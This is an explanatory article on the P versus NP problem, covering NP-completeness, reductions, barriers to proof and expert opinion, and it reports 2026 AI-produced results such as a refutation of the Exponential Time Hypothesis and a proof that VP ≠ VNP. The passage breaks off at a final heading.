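# P versus NP and whether a machine can produce what it can recognise

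## What does the P versus NP problem ask?

P versus NP is an unsolved problem in mathematics and computer science that asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. P is the class of problems that computers can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions they can check quickly. Computer scientists gave the question its present form in the early 1970s, though the logician Kurt Gödel had asked much the same question in a 1956 letter. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The computer scientist Stephen Cook wrote the official statement of the problem for Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles's *The Millennium Prize Problems*.

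Sudoku is an everyday example of the problem. Checking a completed grid takes a minute or two, since it only means looking for a repeated digit in nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, but filling the grid in can take an evening. Richard Karp, one of the founders of the subject, uses sudoku and jigsaws as the examples in the short popular text *P Versus NP*. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow imagines an employee of Meta whose boss wants 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, a group that mathematicians call a clique. If a colleague hands over a list of 300 names, the employee has 44,850 pairs to look up, which is easy for a computer. Without the list, nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300, and there are far too many to try.

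A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be solved efficiently. There are more than 300 billion trillion ways to sort 40 students into pairs, as Fortnow (2009) notes in *The Status of the P Versus NP Problem*. In 1965, Jack Edmonds published an efficient method for finding a pairing in which all the partners are compatible, without checking every possibility. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding cliques or solving sudoku grids, also has an efficient method.

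Much of the interest in the problem comes from how widely this pattern seems to apply. Arora and Barak (2007) write in their textbook *Computational Complexity* that appreciating a Beethoven sonata is far easier than composing one, and that verifying a proof is easier than coming up with it. But "appreciating" is vague, unlike checking a sudoku, and the mathematical problem covers only checking that can be precisely defined.

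### Polynomial time, P and NP

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about an input written as a string of symbols. Does this network contain a clique of m people? Does this partly filled grid have a solution? An algorithm runs in polynomial time if there is a fixed number k such that it finishes within nᵏ + k steps on every input of n symbols. P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.

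Polynomial time is an imperfect stand-in for "fast". Cook concedes in his official statement of the problem that an algorithm that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps could never finish even on an input of ten symbols. Polynomial time is still a very useful standard because it hardly depends on the machine. The Turing machine, the simple model of a computer that theorists use, can generally simulate richer models while at most squaring or cubing the running time, and the square or cube of a polynomial is still a polynomial. Cook also defends the working thesis that a natural problem has a practical algorithm if and only if it has a polynomial-time one.

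The definition concerns growth, so it doesn't apply to a single 9 × 9 sudoku. The theoretical problem is sudoku on grids of every size. Similarly, the clique problem must include the size of the group as part of the input. If the size is fixed at 300, trying every group takes roughly n³⁰⁰ steps, which is polynomial but impractical.

NP contains the decision problems in which every "yes" has a short proof. Formally, a problem belongs to NP if there are a polynomial-time algorithm V, called the verifier, and a polynomial p such that, for every input x:

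> x is a yes-instance exactly when some string w, with |w| ≤ p(|x|), makes V(x, w) accept.

The bars denote length. The string w is called a witness, or in some textbooks a certificate. For the clique problem the witness is the list of names, and for sudoku it is the completed grid. If the right answer is yes, at least one witness exists. If it is no, V rejects every string, so it never accepts a false claim. The bound on length keeps the witness short enough for a fast verifier to read. The definition does not specify how to find w.

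Every problem in P is also in NP, because a verifier can solve the problem itself and ignore w. An algorithm can solve any NP problem in exponential time by trying every possible w. P = NP would mean that every problem in NP also has a polynomial-time algorithm. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time" rather than "not polynomial". The name comes from an older definition that uses an imaginary machine with a choice of moves at each step. A sequence of choices that leads the machine to answer yes serves as the witness.

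### One formula

The standard example of an NP problem is satisfiability, or SAT. The input is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and the question is whether some setting of the variables makes the whole formula true. Take this one, and call it F:

> (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃)

Each bracket is a clause, and each entry in a bracket, such as x₁ or "not x₁", is a literal. A clause is true when at least one of its literals is true, and F is true when all four clauses are true. Since every clause has three literals, F is also an instance of 3-SAT, the version of the problem restricted to such clauses.

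Suppose someone proposes the assignment x₁ true, x₂ false, x₃ false. Checking it takes one pass through the formula:

| Clause | Why true, false, false passes | The one assignment that fails |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ or x₂ or x₃ | x₁ is true | false, false, false |
| not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃ | "not x₂" is true | true, true, false |
| not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃ | "not x₃" is true | true, false, true |
| not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃ | "not x₂" and "not x₃" are true | true, true, true |

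So this assignment is a witness that F is satisfiable. The last column shows that the four clauses exclude four of the eight possible assignments, which leaves four solutions.

With three variables, trying every assignment is easy. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, about 1.27 × 10³⁰, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. Checking a single assignment still takes only one pass through the formula. There are faster ways to solve 3-SAT than trying every assignment. When Cook wrote the official statement, the best proven bound was about 1.5ⁿ steps for n variables, which is far smaller than 2ⁿ but still exponential. Practical programs do far better than such bounds suggest. Fortnow's 2009 survey reports that SAT solvers in competitions can often settle formulas with a million variables. But P versus NP is about whether a method can be guaranteed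 to be fast on every formula, including the hardest ones.

### Reductions and NP-completeness

SAT is important because of reductions, which are ways of rewriting one problem as another. Problem A reduces to problem B if a polynomial-time algorithm turns each input x for A into an input f(x) for B that has the same yes-or-no answer. Anyone with a fast method for B can then solve A quickly by translating the input, running the method for B, and reporting its answer.

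3-SAT can be reduced to the clique problem with a graph adapted from one that Cook built in 1971. For F, the graph represents a party with one guest for each literal in each clause, twelve in all. Two guests are friends if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, as x₂ and "not x₂" would. Of the 54 pairs of guests from different clauses, 11 are contradictory, which leaves 43 friendships. The question is then whether the party contains four mutual friends.

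If some assignment makes F true, there are four mutual friends. Each clause has at least one literal that is true under that assignment, and choosing one such literal from each clause gives four guests who are all friends, because they come from different clauses and literals that are all true at once cannot contradict each other. When x₁ is true and x₂ and x₃ are false, one such group is x₁ from the first clause, "not x₂" from the second, "not x₃" from the third and "not x₂" from the fourth. Conversely, any four mutual friends must come from four different clauses, because guests from the same clause are never friends. No two of their literals contradict each other, so some assignment makes all four true, which makes F true.

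Drawing up the friendships does not require knowing whether F has a solution. The same procedure turns a formula with 1,000 clauses into a network of 3,000 guests, in which the task is to find a clique of 1,000. A fast method for finding cliques would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, even though the two problems look quite different.

A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. It is not obvious that any natural problem could meet this condition, since the condition covers every NP problem anyone could define. Cook proved in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971) that SAT does. For any problem in NP, with verifier V and input x, the proof constructs a logical formula that describes V's run on x. The formula has one variable for each statement of the form "at step t, square s of the tape holds this symbol", and similar variables for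 the position of the machine's head and for its internal state. Its clauses require that the tape starts with x on it, that each square holds exactly one symbol at a time, that each step follows from the previous one by the machine's rules, and that the run ends in acceptance. The symbols of the witness w are left as unknowns, so the formula is satisfiable exactly when some witness makes V accept. The formula stays reasonably short because V takes only polynomially many steps and each step affects only a small part of the tape.

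Cook's original theorem differs slightly from the modern one. It concerns tautologies, formulas that are true under every assignment, and its reductions may use a hypothetical solver many times. Karp later introduced the now-standard reduction, which translates each question into a single question for the solver.

Leonid Levin had independently reached the same idea in the Soviet Union. *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin, 1973) lists six "universal" problems to which all others of the type reduce, including a version of satisfiability. By his own account in *Hardness of Search Problems*, Levin did not think much of these universality results at the time. He thought the result worth publishing was an algorithm that solves any search problem as fast as possible up to a constant factor. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov agreed to support the submission only if Levin included the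 universality results as well.

In *Reducibility among Combinatorial Problems*, Karp (1972) showed how common the phenomenon is by proving that 21 problems, including satisfiability and classic problems of covering, packing, routing and scheduling, either all have polynomial-time algorithms or all lack them. In an introduction to a 2010 reprint, Karp recalled that after Cook's paper it was "immediately apparent" that many familiar problems would turn out this way, and that most of the reductions were easy to find. He could not find reductions for a few problems, including testing whether a number is prime. Karp wrote in the paper's opening passage, reproduced in Computational Complexity (2005), that the theorems "strongly suggest, but do not imply" that the problems will stay intractable. By December 2026 Fortnow put the number of equivalent problems in the tens of thousands, and a polynomial-time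 algorithm for any of them would prove P = NP.

### Checking, deciding and finding

People use "solving" a problem to mean three different abilities: checking an answer that someone else supplies, as in the table above; deciding from the formula alone whether any answer exists; and finding one. From the start, Levin defined the problem of finding a suitable y separately from the problem of determining whether such a y exists, and he based both definitions on a property that an algorithm can verify quickly. P and NP are classes of yes-or-no questions, so the P versus NP problem is officially about deciding, although most people with a problem to solve would rather have the answer itself.

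For SAT this makes no difference. Suppose someone has a fast decider, a program that reads a formula and returns only "yes" or "no". They can find a solution of F by running the decider four times.

1. Is F satisfiable? Yes.
2. Set x₁ to true. The first clause is now true and drops out, and "not x₁" is no longer any help to the others, so what remains is (not x₂ or x₃) and (x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃). Is that satisfiable? Yes, so keep x₁ true.
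3. Set x₂ to true as well. What remains is (x₃) and (not x₃). Is that satisfiable? No, so x₂ must be false. With x₂ false, the only clause left is (not x₃).
4. Set x₃ to true. Is (not x₃) satisfiable now? No, so x₃ must be false.

The answers give true, false, false, the assignment from the table. The method works for every formula because a formula is satisfiable exactly when it is still satisfiable with x₁ set to true or with x₁ set to false. This property is called self-reducibility, and *The Power of Self-Reducibility* (Hemaspaandra, 2019) is a tutorial built around it. If the answer for one value is "no", there is no need to ask about the other, because the previous answer guaranteed that a solution exists. A formula with n variables therefore takes at most n + 1 questions, so 100 variables take at most 101 questions instead of about 10³⁰ trials.

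The conclusion extends to all of NP, because any NP problem can be translated into SAT and a satisfying assignment of the resulting formula can be quickly converted into a witness for the original problem. Arora and Barak use this to prove that if P = NP, then for every problem in NP some polynomial-time algorithm finds a witness whenever one exists. Conversely, an algorithm that finds witnesses can be used to decide the problem by running it and checking what it returns.

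Outside the NP-complete problems, though, deciding whether an answer exists can be easier than finding one. For example, a whole number N is composite if it has a divisor other than 1 and itself, and the natural witness is such a divisor. A polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether N is composite has been known since the early 2000s, but it can establish that a divisor exists without producing one. Finding the divisor is the factoring problem. Cook's official statement calls a polynomial-time algorithm for factoring unlikely, and the RSA encryption scheme depends on the problem's difficulty. An algorithm that could decide in polynomial time whether N has a divisor greater than 1 and smaller than a given number a could also be used to find one efficiently. Halving the range of possible values with each question would find the smallest prime divisor of a 200-digit number after about 660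 questions. How much a decision algorithm helps in finding an answer therefore depends on which yes-or-no questions it can decide.

### What could prove that no solution exists?

A satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable. It is much less clear what would prove that a formula is unsatisfiable. One failed assignment is not enough, since F has four solutions even though setting all three variables to false does not satisfy it. Adding four clauses to F, one to exclude each solution, produces a formula with no solutions. A proof of this could list all eight assignments and name a clause that each one violates. For 100 variables, such a list would have more than 10³⁰ lines.

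Some unsatisfiable formulas have much shorter refutations. The pair (x₃) and (not x₃), from the third question above, can be refuted in one line. But nobody has found a kind of proof that stays short for every unsatisfiable formula.

The class coNP contains the decision problems in which every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" belongs to it, because a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. The formal definition replaces "some" with "every" in the definition of NP, so x is a yes-instance exactly when V accepts with every string w of the permitted length. NP and coNP overlap, so coNP is not the set of problems outside NP, as its name might suggest. Every problem in P belongs to both classes, since a fast algorithm needs no witness for either answer. The question of whether N has a divisor greater than 1 and smaller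 than a also belongs to both. Any such divisor proves a "yes", and the complete list of N's prime factors proves a "no", because a checker can multiply them together, confirm that each is prime, and see that none is smaller than a.

Most researchers believe that NP and coNP differ, which would mean that no proof system has short proofs for all tautologies. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, so proving it would also settle P versus NP. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm for SAT would return "unsatisfiable" as quickly and reliably as "satisfiable". Anyone could then check a "no" by running the algorithm, so P, NP and coNP would coincide.

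The distinction matters when judging quality. One can confirm that a delivery route is at most 1,000 kilometres long by adding up its distances. Confirming that it is the *shortest* route requires ruling out every shorter one, and the route itself does not show that none exists. A witness can therefore make it easy to recognise work that meets a standard without making it any easier to recognise the best work possible.

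### Generators, discriminators and indistinguishability

A verifier checks an answer against a question. Describing imitation requires looser terms, because a good forgery only has to resemble what another source would have produced, even if it isn't the correct answer to anything.

A generator is a procedure that produces outputs, usually from random bits, so different bits can give different outputs. A discriminator is a procedure that accepts or rejects an output, for example by guessing whether a person or a machine made it. Unlike the verifiers in the definition of NP, a discriminator may make mistakes. Some mistakes are unavoidable in this example, because a person and a machine can write the same sentence.

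Two sources are indistinguishable if no discriminator within a stated budget of time can tell them apart much better than by chance. In symbols, for sources A and B and a small margin ε, every discriminator D within the budget satisfies

> | Pr[D accepts an output of A] − Pr[D accepts an output of B] | ≤ ε,

where Pr stands for probability.

How well a discriminator can tell two sources apart can depend on how much of their output it can read. For example, let source A be 100 tosses of a fair coin, and let source B toss the coin once and then alternate heads and tails until it has 100 results. A discriminator that reads only one result cannot separate them, because every position shows heads half the time in both. The first two results always differ in B but differ only half the time in A. If the sources are equally likely, a discriminator that labels the sequence B when those results differ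 and A when they match will be right three times out of four. A discriminator that reads the whole sequence will almost never make an error.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that is meant to pass for random. With a 100-bit seed and a 1,000-bit output, it can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. A discriminator with unlimited time could run the generator on every seed and flag any string that matches an output, and it would almost never flag a truly random string by mistake. In a realistic amount of time, a discriminator cannot try all 2¹⁰⁰ seeds, or about 10³⁰. Deciding whether some seed produces a given string is a problem in NP, with the seed as the witness.

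## How close is P versus NP to being settled?

If P equalled NP, a discriminator would not have to try every seed, because some polynomial-time algorithm could decide whether any seed produces a given string. As of early December 2026, nobody has proved or disproved that such an algorithm exists. AI systems have solved several related problems since October. In his December post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow ranks P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics, now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. Most specialists expect that P ≠ NP, but they disagree widely about when a proof will come.

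### What specialists believe

William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled his colleagues about P versus NP three times. The latest results appeared in 2019 in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*. Of 124 respondents, 109 (88%) thought P ≠ NP and 15 (12%) thought P = NP. Among the people Gasarch knew to have thought seriously about the problem, the split was 99% to 1%.

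The majority was smaller in the earlier polls, at 61% in 2002 and 83% in 2012, but much of the rise comes from the form of the question. In 2002, 22 of the 100 respondents said they didn't know. The 2019 survey offered a choice between yes and no, and nobody abstained. Among people who picked a side, the share for P ≠ NP was 87% in 2002, 91% in 2012 and 88% in 2019, so opinion has hardly moved.

The usual reason for believing that P ≠ NP is that tens of thousands of equivalent problems have come up across science and industry, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. Fortnow adds that a fast algorithm would have to find a needle in a haystack with almost no structure to guide the search, though he concedes that this intuition is not a proof. In the 2019 poll, he compared people who think P = NP to people who think Elvis is still alive.

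Gasarch's column names Donald Knuth, Richard Lipton, Moshe Vardi and Emanuele Viola as serious researchers who lean towards P = NP. Knuth commented in the poll that P = NP only requires a fast algorithm to exist, and mathematicians can sometimes prove that an algorithm exists without being able to write it down. Another respondent, Dmytro Taranovsky, sided with the majority but thought the uncertainty substantial, because "we fundamentally do not understand computation." That caution seems fair, since a long failure to find fast algorithms is weaker evidence against P = NP when nobody can say what fast algorithms can do.

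Gasarch also asked believers in P ≠ NP which answer they would expect if they heard that someone had settled the question, but not which way. Of the 89 people who answered, 17 would switch to P = NP. This can be consistent with their original belief, because one clever algorithm could prove P = NP at any time, whereas a proof of P ≠ NP seemed very far away.

### What a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out

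A proof of P ≠ NP has to show that every polynomial-time algorithm fails on an NP-complete problem, including algorithms that do nothing resembling a search. Fortnow (2026) illustrates this in *Respect the P v NP Problem* with a mock algorithm for clique that he got from Gasarch. The algorithm writes the friendships in a network as a table, with a 1 where the row's person and the column's person are friends and a 0 everywhere else. It then computes the table's eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe how the table acts when it multiplies a vector. A table for n people has n eigenvalues, and a computer can find them quickly. If the pth and qth eigenvalues differ by more than 1/k for some pair of primes p and q, the algorithm reports that the network contains a clique of k people.

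An example with three people is enough to refute this nonsensical rule. Suppose Ann and Bob are friends, and Bob and Cat are friends, but Ann and Cat are strangers. The eigenvalues of their table are √2, 0 and −√2. The second and third differ by about 1.41, which is more than 1/3, so by the rule there should be three mutual friends, but there are none. This counterexample doesn't help refute the next strange rule, though, and there are infinitely many. In the more modern version of the difficulty in Fortnow's December post, a proof that P ≠ NP would have to show that no choice of weights lets a neural network of manageable size solve clique.

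Failed proofs that P ≠ NP often rest on an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. The journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* published an article that claimed to prove P ≠ NP by showing that SAT requires something close to exhaustive search. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (2025), Allender and Williams replied that the argument makes such an assumption about SAT algorithms. Amateurs try to prove P = NP at least as often. Lipton and Ken Regan's blog post *Our Thoughts on P=NP* (2020) counts 116 claimed solutions up to 2016, including 62 for P = NP and 49 for P ≠ NP. Regan suggests that it may be easier to imagine having found one algorithm that works than having ruled out every algorithm.

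A single proof can exclude infinitely many algorithms. A commenter on Fortnow's June post pointed to the short proof that no algorithm, however slow, can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever halt. That proof uses diagonalization, which constructs, for each algorithm, a case that the algorithm gets wrong, typically by simulating the algorithm and then doing the opposite. Fortnow complains that simulation is the only known way to handle polynomial-time algorithms in general, and a theorem from 1975 shows that simulation and diagonalization alone cannot settle P versus NP.

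### Three barriers

That theorem established **relativization**, the first of three "barriers", which are results showing that a whole style of proof cannot work. It concerns oracles, imaginary devices that each answer any question of one fixed kind in a single step. If every algorithm can consult the same oracle, simulation still works, because the simulating program can pass each question on to the oracle. So if simulation and diagonalization alone proved P ≠ NP, the same proof would show that P ≠ NP with every oracle.

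Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found one oracle with which P = NP and another with which P ≠ NP. The first can solve any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which makes it so powerful that having a witness no longer helps. The second acts like a box that accepts at most one password of each length. Anyone holding an n-bit password can prove that it exists with one question to the box, but an algorithm that has to find out whether one exists may need to try nearly all 2ⁿ possibilities. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, uses this pair of oracles as his example of a formal barrier. A proof that holds regardless of the oracle would have to give the same answer with both, so no such proof can settle P versus NP.

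The **natural proofs** barrier, which Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described in 1994, concerns circuits, which are fixed networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates. Every polynomial-time algorithm yields a polynomial-size circuit for each input length, so proving that SAT needs circuits larger than polynomial size would prove P ≠ NP. Such proofs usually rely on a property that the hard function has and that no function with a small circuit has. Razborov and Rudich noticed that, in the known proofs, a fair share of all functions had the property, and an algorithm could test for it efficiently when given a function's complete table of outputs.

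Such a property is a discriminator that accepts many random tables and rejects every table that a small circuit can produce. But cryptographers believe that small circuits with a short random seed built in can produce tables that no efficient discriminator can tell from random ones. If they are right, no property of this kind can separate SAT from everything that small circuits compute, because a hardness proof that used one would break the hardness that pseudorandomness depends on. *A Panel on P vs NP* (2017), another post on Lipton and Regan's blog, gives the example of the discrete logarithm, a problem that underlies many encryption schemes and that would become easier for circuits to compute if there were a natural proof of its hardness for them.

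By 1990 complexity theorists had a technique called arithmetization that escapes relativization. It turns logic into arithmetic by writing true as 1 and false as 0, so that "x and y" becomes xy and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. At x = 3 and y = 5, the second formula gives −7. This value has no logical meaning, but such extra values let a checker catch a dishonest prover who answers correctly only on zeros and ones. The technique led to the theorem IP = PSPACE, which describes the claims a checker can verify by questioning a powerful but untrusted prover. As Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More*, the proof does not relativize. An ordinary oracle answers questions only about strings of zeros and ones, so it doesn't provide the extra values.

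In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that arithmetization can't settle P versus NP either, even in combination with diagonalization. This limit is called the **algebrization** barrier. They allowed the oracle to answer questions about the extra values as well, which makes arithmetization work again. They then found oracles of this kind with which P = NP, and others with which P ≠ NP.

None of this is evidence that P = NP. The barriers are useful mainly as a quick test of new arguments. An argument that would work equally well with any oracle attached contains a mistake.

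### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP means only that 3-SAT takes more than polynomial time. Many researchers relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of variables. Chen, Rothblum and colleagues describe ETH as a strengthening of P ≠ NP in *On Exponential-Time Hypotheses, Derandomization, and Circuit Lower Bounds*. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT in 2^√n steps would disprove ETH but not P ≠ NP, because 2^√n still grows much faster than any polynomial.

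ETH is false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation by one of its models, with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Anthropic released its own paper soon afterwards. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, for formulas with n variables, m clauses and any fixed clause length, as

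> (n + m)^O(1) · 2^(O(n · log log n / √log n)).

The O stands for constants that don't depend on n or m. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments. The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH.

The fraction log log n / √log n multiplies n in the exponent. It tends to zero, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for every positive c, but it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, the fraction equals 1 for 65,536 variables, which is no improvement on trying all 2ⁿ assignments. It falls to one half at n = 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

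The actual algorithm needs even larger inputs before it shows any benefit. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates from the paper's own parameters that the version achieving the stated bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. For the version in the paper's main text, the threshold is 2^(10¹⁰) variables. No computer could store a formula that large. Fortnow, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), judges that no version of the algorithm will ever beat CDCL, the method that practical SAT solvers use.

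Other researchers quickly simplified the proof. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted follow-ups with weaker bounds but clearer proofs. In November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. John D. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own and that ChatGPT was invaluable for exploring definitions and approaches. Simpler proofs make it less likely that the result depends on an undetected error, but they don't bring the algorithm closer to practical use.

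The refutation also gives no faster algorithm for many other NP-complete problems. Subset Sum asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target, and its best algorithms still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps. The best algorithms for the Travelling Salesman problem with n cities take roughly 2ⁿ. Translating these problems into 3-SAT doesn't help, because the translation produces too many variables. One natural way to describe a tour of 100 cities uses a variable for each statement "city i is the jth stop", which makes 10,000 variables. Even if an algorithm cut the exponent to a tenth of the number of variables, it would need about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, against 2¹⁰⁰ for the direct method. Fortnow writes that subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, where the power of n tends to zero, and the new algorithm is far slower than that.

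However, many results that relied on ETH have lost their support. For example, ETH implied that no algorithm could find cliques of size k much faster than by trying all groups of that size, as far as the dependence on k goes. That may still be true, but it now needs a different justification. The refutation also disproves the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which says that for long enough clauses no algorithm can do much better than 2ⁿ. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, Fortnow (2016) had warned that nobody could be completely confident in SETH, though he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon. Paul Beame had called it plausible in the 2019 poll that P ≠ NP and SETH is false.

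### VP ≠ VNP

The ETH result was an algorithm, so it was a surprise in the direction of P = NP. A month later, on 23 November, Anthropic released a result in the other direction, a proof that VP ≠ VNP. Leslie Valiant had conjectured this algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP in 1979. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day.

The conjecture compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both combine products of entries, with one entry from each row and each column. The determinant subtracts some of these products, while the permanent adds them all. An n × n table has n! such products, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for n = 20. The minus signs allow so much cancellation that a computer can find the determinant in polynomial time. For the permanent, the best known methods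 take about 2ⁿ steps.

Suppose a matrix has a row for each worker and a column for each job, with a 1 where the worker can do the job and a 0 where they can't. The permanent of the matrix is the number of ways to give every worker a different job they can do. Finding one such assignment is easy, but Valiant showed that counting them all is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

An algebraic circuit starts from variables and constants and combines them by addition and multiplication, reusing intermediate results freely. VP contains the families of polynomials, of modest degree, that such circuits can compute with polynomially many operations. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of a VP polynomial, and includes the permanent. VP ≠ VNP therefore means that polynomial-size algebraic circuits cannot compute the permanent. Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, reports that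 Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of

> 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))

operations, where Ω again hides a constant. With that constant set to 1, the bound is n² for n = 256, n⁴ for n = 2⁶⁴ and n⁸ for n = 2⁵¹². The power keeps growing, so no fixed polynomial suffices, although the bound is far below 2ⁿ. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives OpenAI's bound as the slightly weaker one with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

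Anthropic's proof splits into two cases and handles one by diagonalization. Aaronson thinks this lets both labs' arguments get past the natural proofs barrier. Anthropic's proof hardly uses the algebraic geometry with which researchers in Geometric Complexity Theory, a well-known programme, had hoped to separate the permanent from the determinant.

VP ≠ VNP does not imply P ≠ NP, for two reasons. First, the permanent is a counting problem, and counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy, as with the workers and jobs. So even a proof that no ordinary algorithm can compute permanents quickly would leave P versus NP open. Second, VP ≠ VNP would not prove that no ordinary algorithm can do this, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary algorithms. An algebraic circuit can only add and multiply, while a program can also inspect the individual digits of a number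 and act on what it finds.

Fortnow illustrates how differently the two kinds of circuit behave. Deciding whether a simple two-layer logical circuit ever outputs "true" is NP-complete. The algebraic version, deciding whether a circuit computes anything other than the zero polynomial, can be solved quickly by evaluating the circuit at random points. A nonzero polynomial of modest degree is zero at only a small fraction of the points in a large range, so a few trials will almost certainly find a nonzero value. Algebraic circuits are easier to analyse because they are simpler, but that simplicity also limits what we can conclude about computers from theorems about them.

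### When might a proof come?

Aaronson's stated confidence in P ≠ NP has barely changed over the year, falling from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH and rising to 96% after the proof that VP ≠ VNP. But on 25 November Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt "for the first time ever, that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far." OpenAI had just proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so no method can multiply large n × n matrices in substantially fewer than n^2.25 arithmetic operations. Aaronson had never expected such a lower bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP itself.

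Fortnow disagrees. In June he wrote that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by human or machine, and he repeated this on 3 December. He compared using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon. In the comments, a reader named Patrick objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months or even days. Fortnow would then need to be confident that human mathematicians would not settle the question in hundreds of years, and it is hard to see what could justify that. Patrick compared the problem to the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. Proving that conjecture also required ruling out every possible arrangement, and it was eventually done with techniques that didn't exist when Kepler posed it.

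Some of Fortnow's supporting arguments now look weaker. In June he saw a "huge chasm" between the combinatorial problem that AI had just solved and the Millennium Prize Problems. He also couldn't get an AI to produce a full Lean proof of even a trivial fact about P. *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (Gasarch, 2026) recounts a conversation on 1 September in which Fortnow said that an AI solution to a Millennium problem "might not be for a while". A week later, OpenAI announced such a solution. By November Fortnow had given up predicting what AI would prove next, but he still held that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

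That last claim is also open to question. *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof that colouring the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour takes at least six colours. The model took an entirely different approach from the one behind the previous lower bound of five, which came from an intricate network of points. Gasarch had assumed that the model had searched for a bigger network.

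His argument about easier questions has held up better. In June Fortnow suggested that ambitious provers should start with two problems that ought to be "galactically simpler" than P ≠ NP, and predicted that they would fail there too. One is to show that SAT has no quadratic-time algorithm. The other is to show that ordinary algorithms can do the work of any fast randomised algorithm in less than exponential time. Neither appears to have been solved by early December. OpenAI proved in October that randomness adds no power to algorithms with very little memory, but that result is narrower than Fortnow's problem about randomised algorithms.

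Known limits on algorithms for SAT fall far short of what a proof of P ≠ NP needs. According to the entry *Push the SAT time-space lower bound* in an online catalogue of unsolved questions, the best result as of August 2026 was that no algorithm with very little memory can solve SAT in n^c steps if c is below about 1.80. The known technique provably cannot raise that exponent. So nobody could rule out an algorithm that solves SAT in n² steps, even with very little memory. A proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out algorithms that take n¹⁰⁰ steps, or any other polynomial number, however much memory they use. The lower bounds that impressed Aaronson are about algebraic computation, and none of them closes this gap.

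Patrick's objection still defeats the claim that no proof will come within a lifetime, since the lack of an approach today is poor evidence about what decades of machine research might produce. But the objection gives no reason to expect a proof next year. Precise forecasts of an early solution have also done badly. In 2010 *New Scientist* put the chance of a solution by 2024 at roughly 50%, as Lipton and Regan recall in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019).

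Rumours about unpublished AI results have circulated since late November. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports speculation that AI companies are withholding results too dangerous to publish, and Aaronson says he is virtually certain that they have unpublished "bombshells" in cryptography. In early December, the *Math* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI listed as a rumour a Washington Post report that the US National Security Agency had warned technology firms about an unpublished AI discovery. A method for breaking a widely used code would not necessarily settle P versus NP. For example, a fast factoring algorithm would break RSA but, as far as anyone knows, would not make SAT any easier.

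## If P equalled NP, could a machine produce whatever it can recognise?

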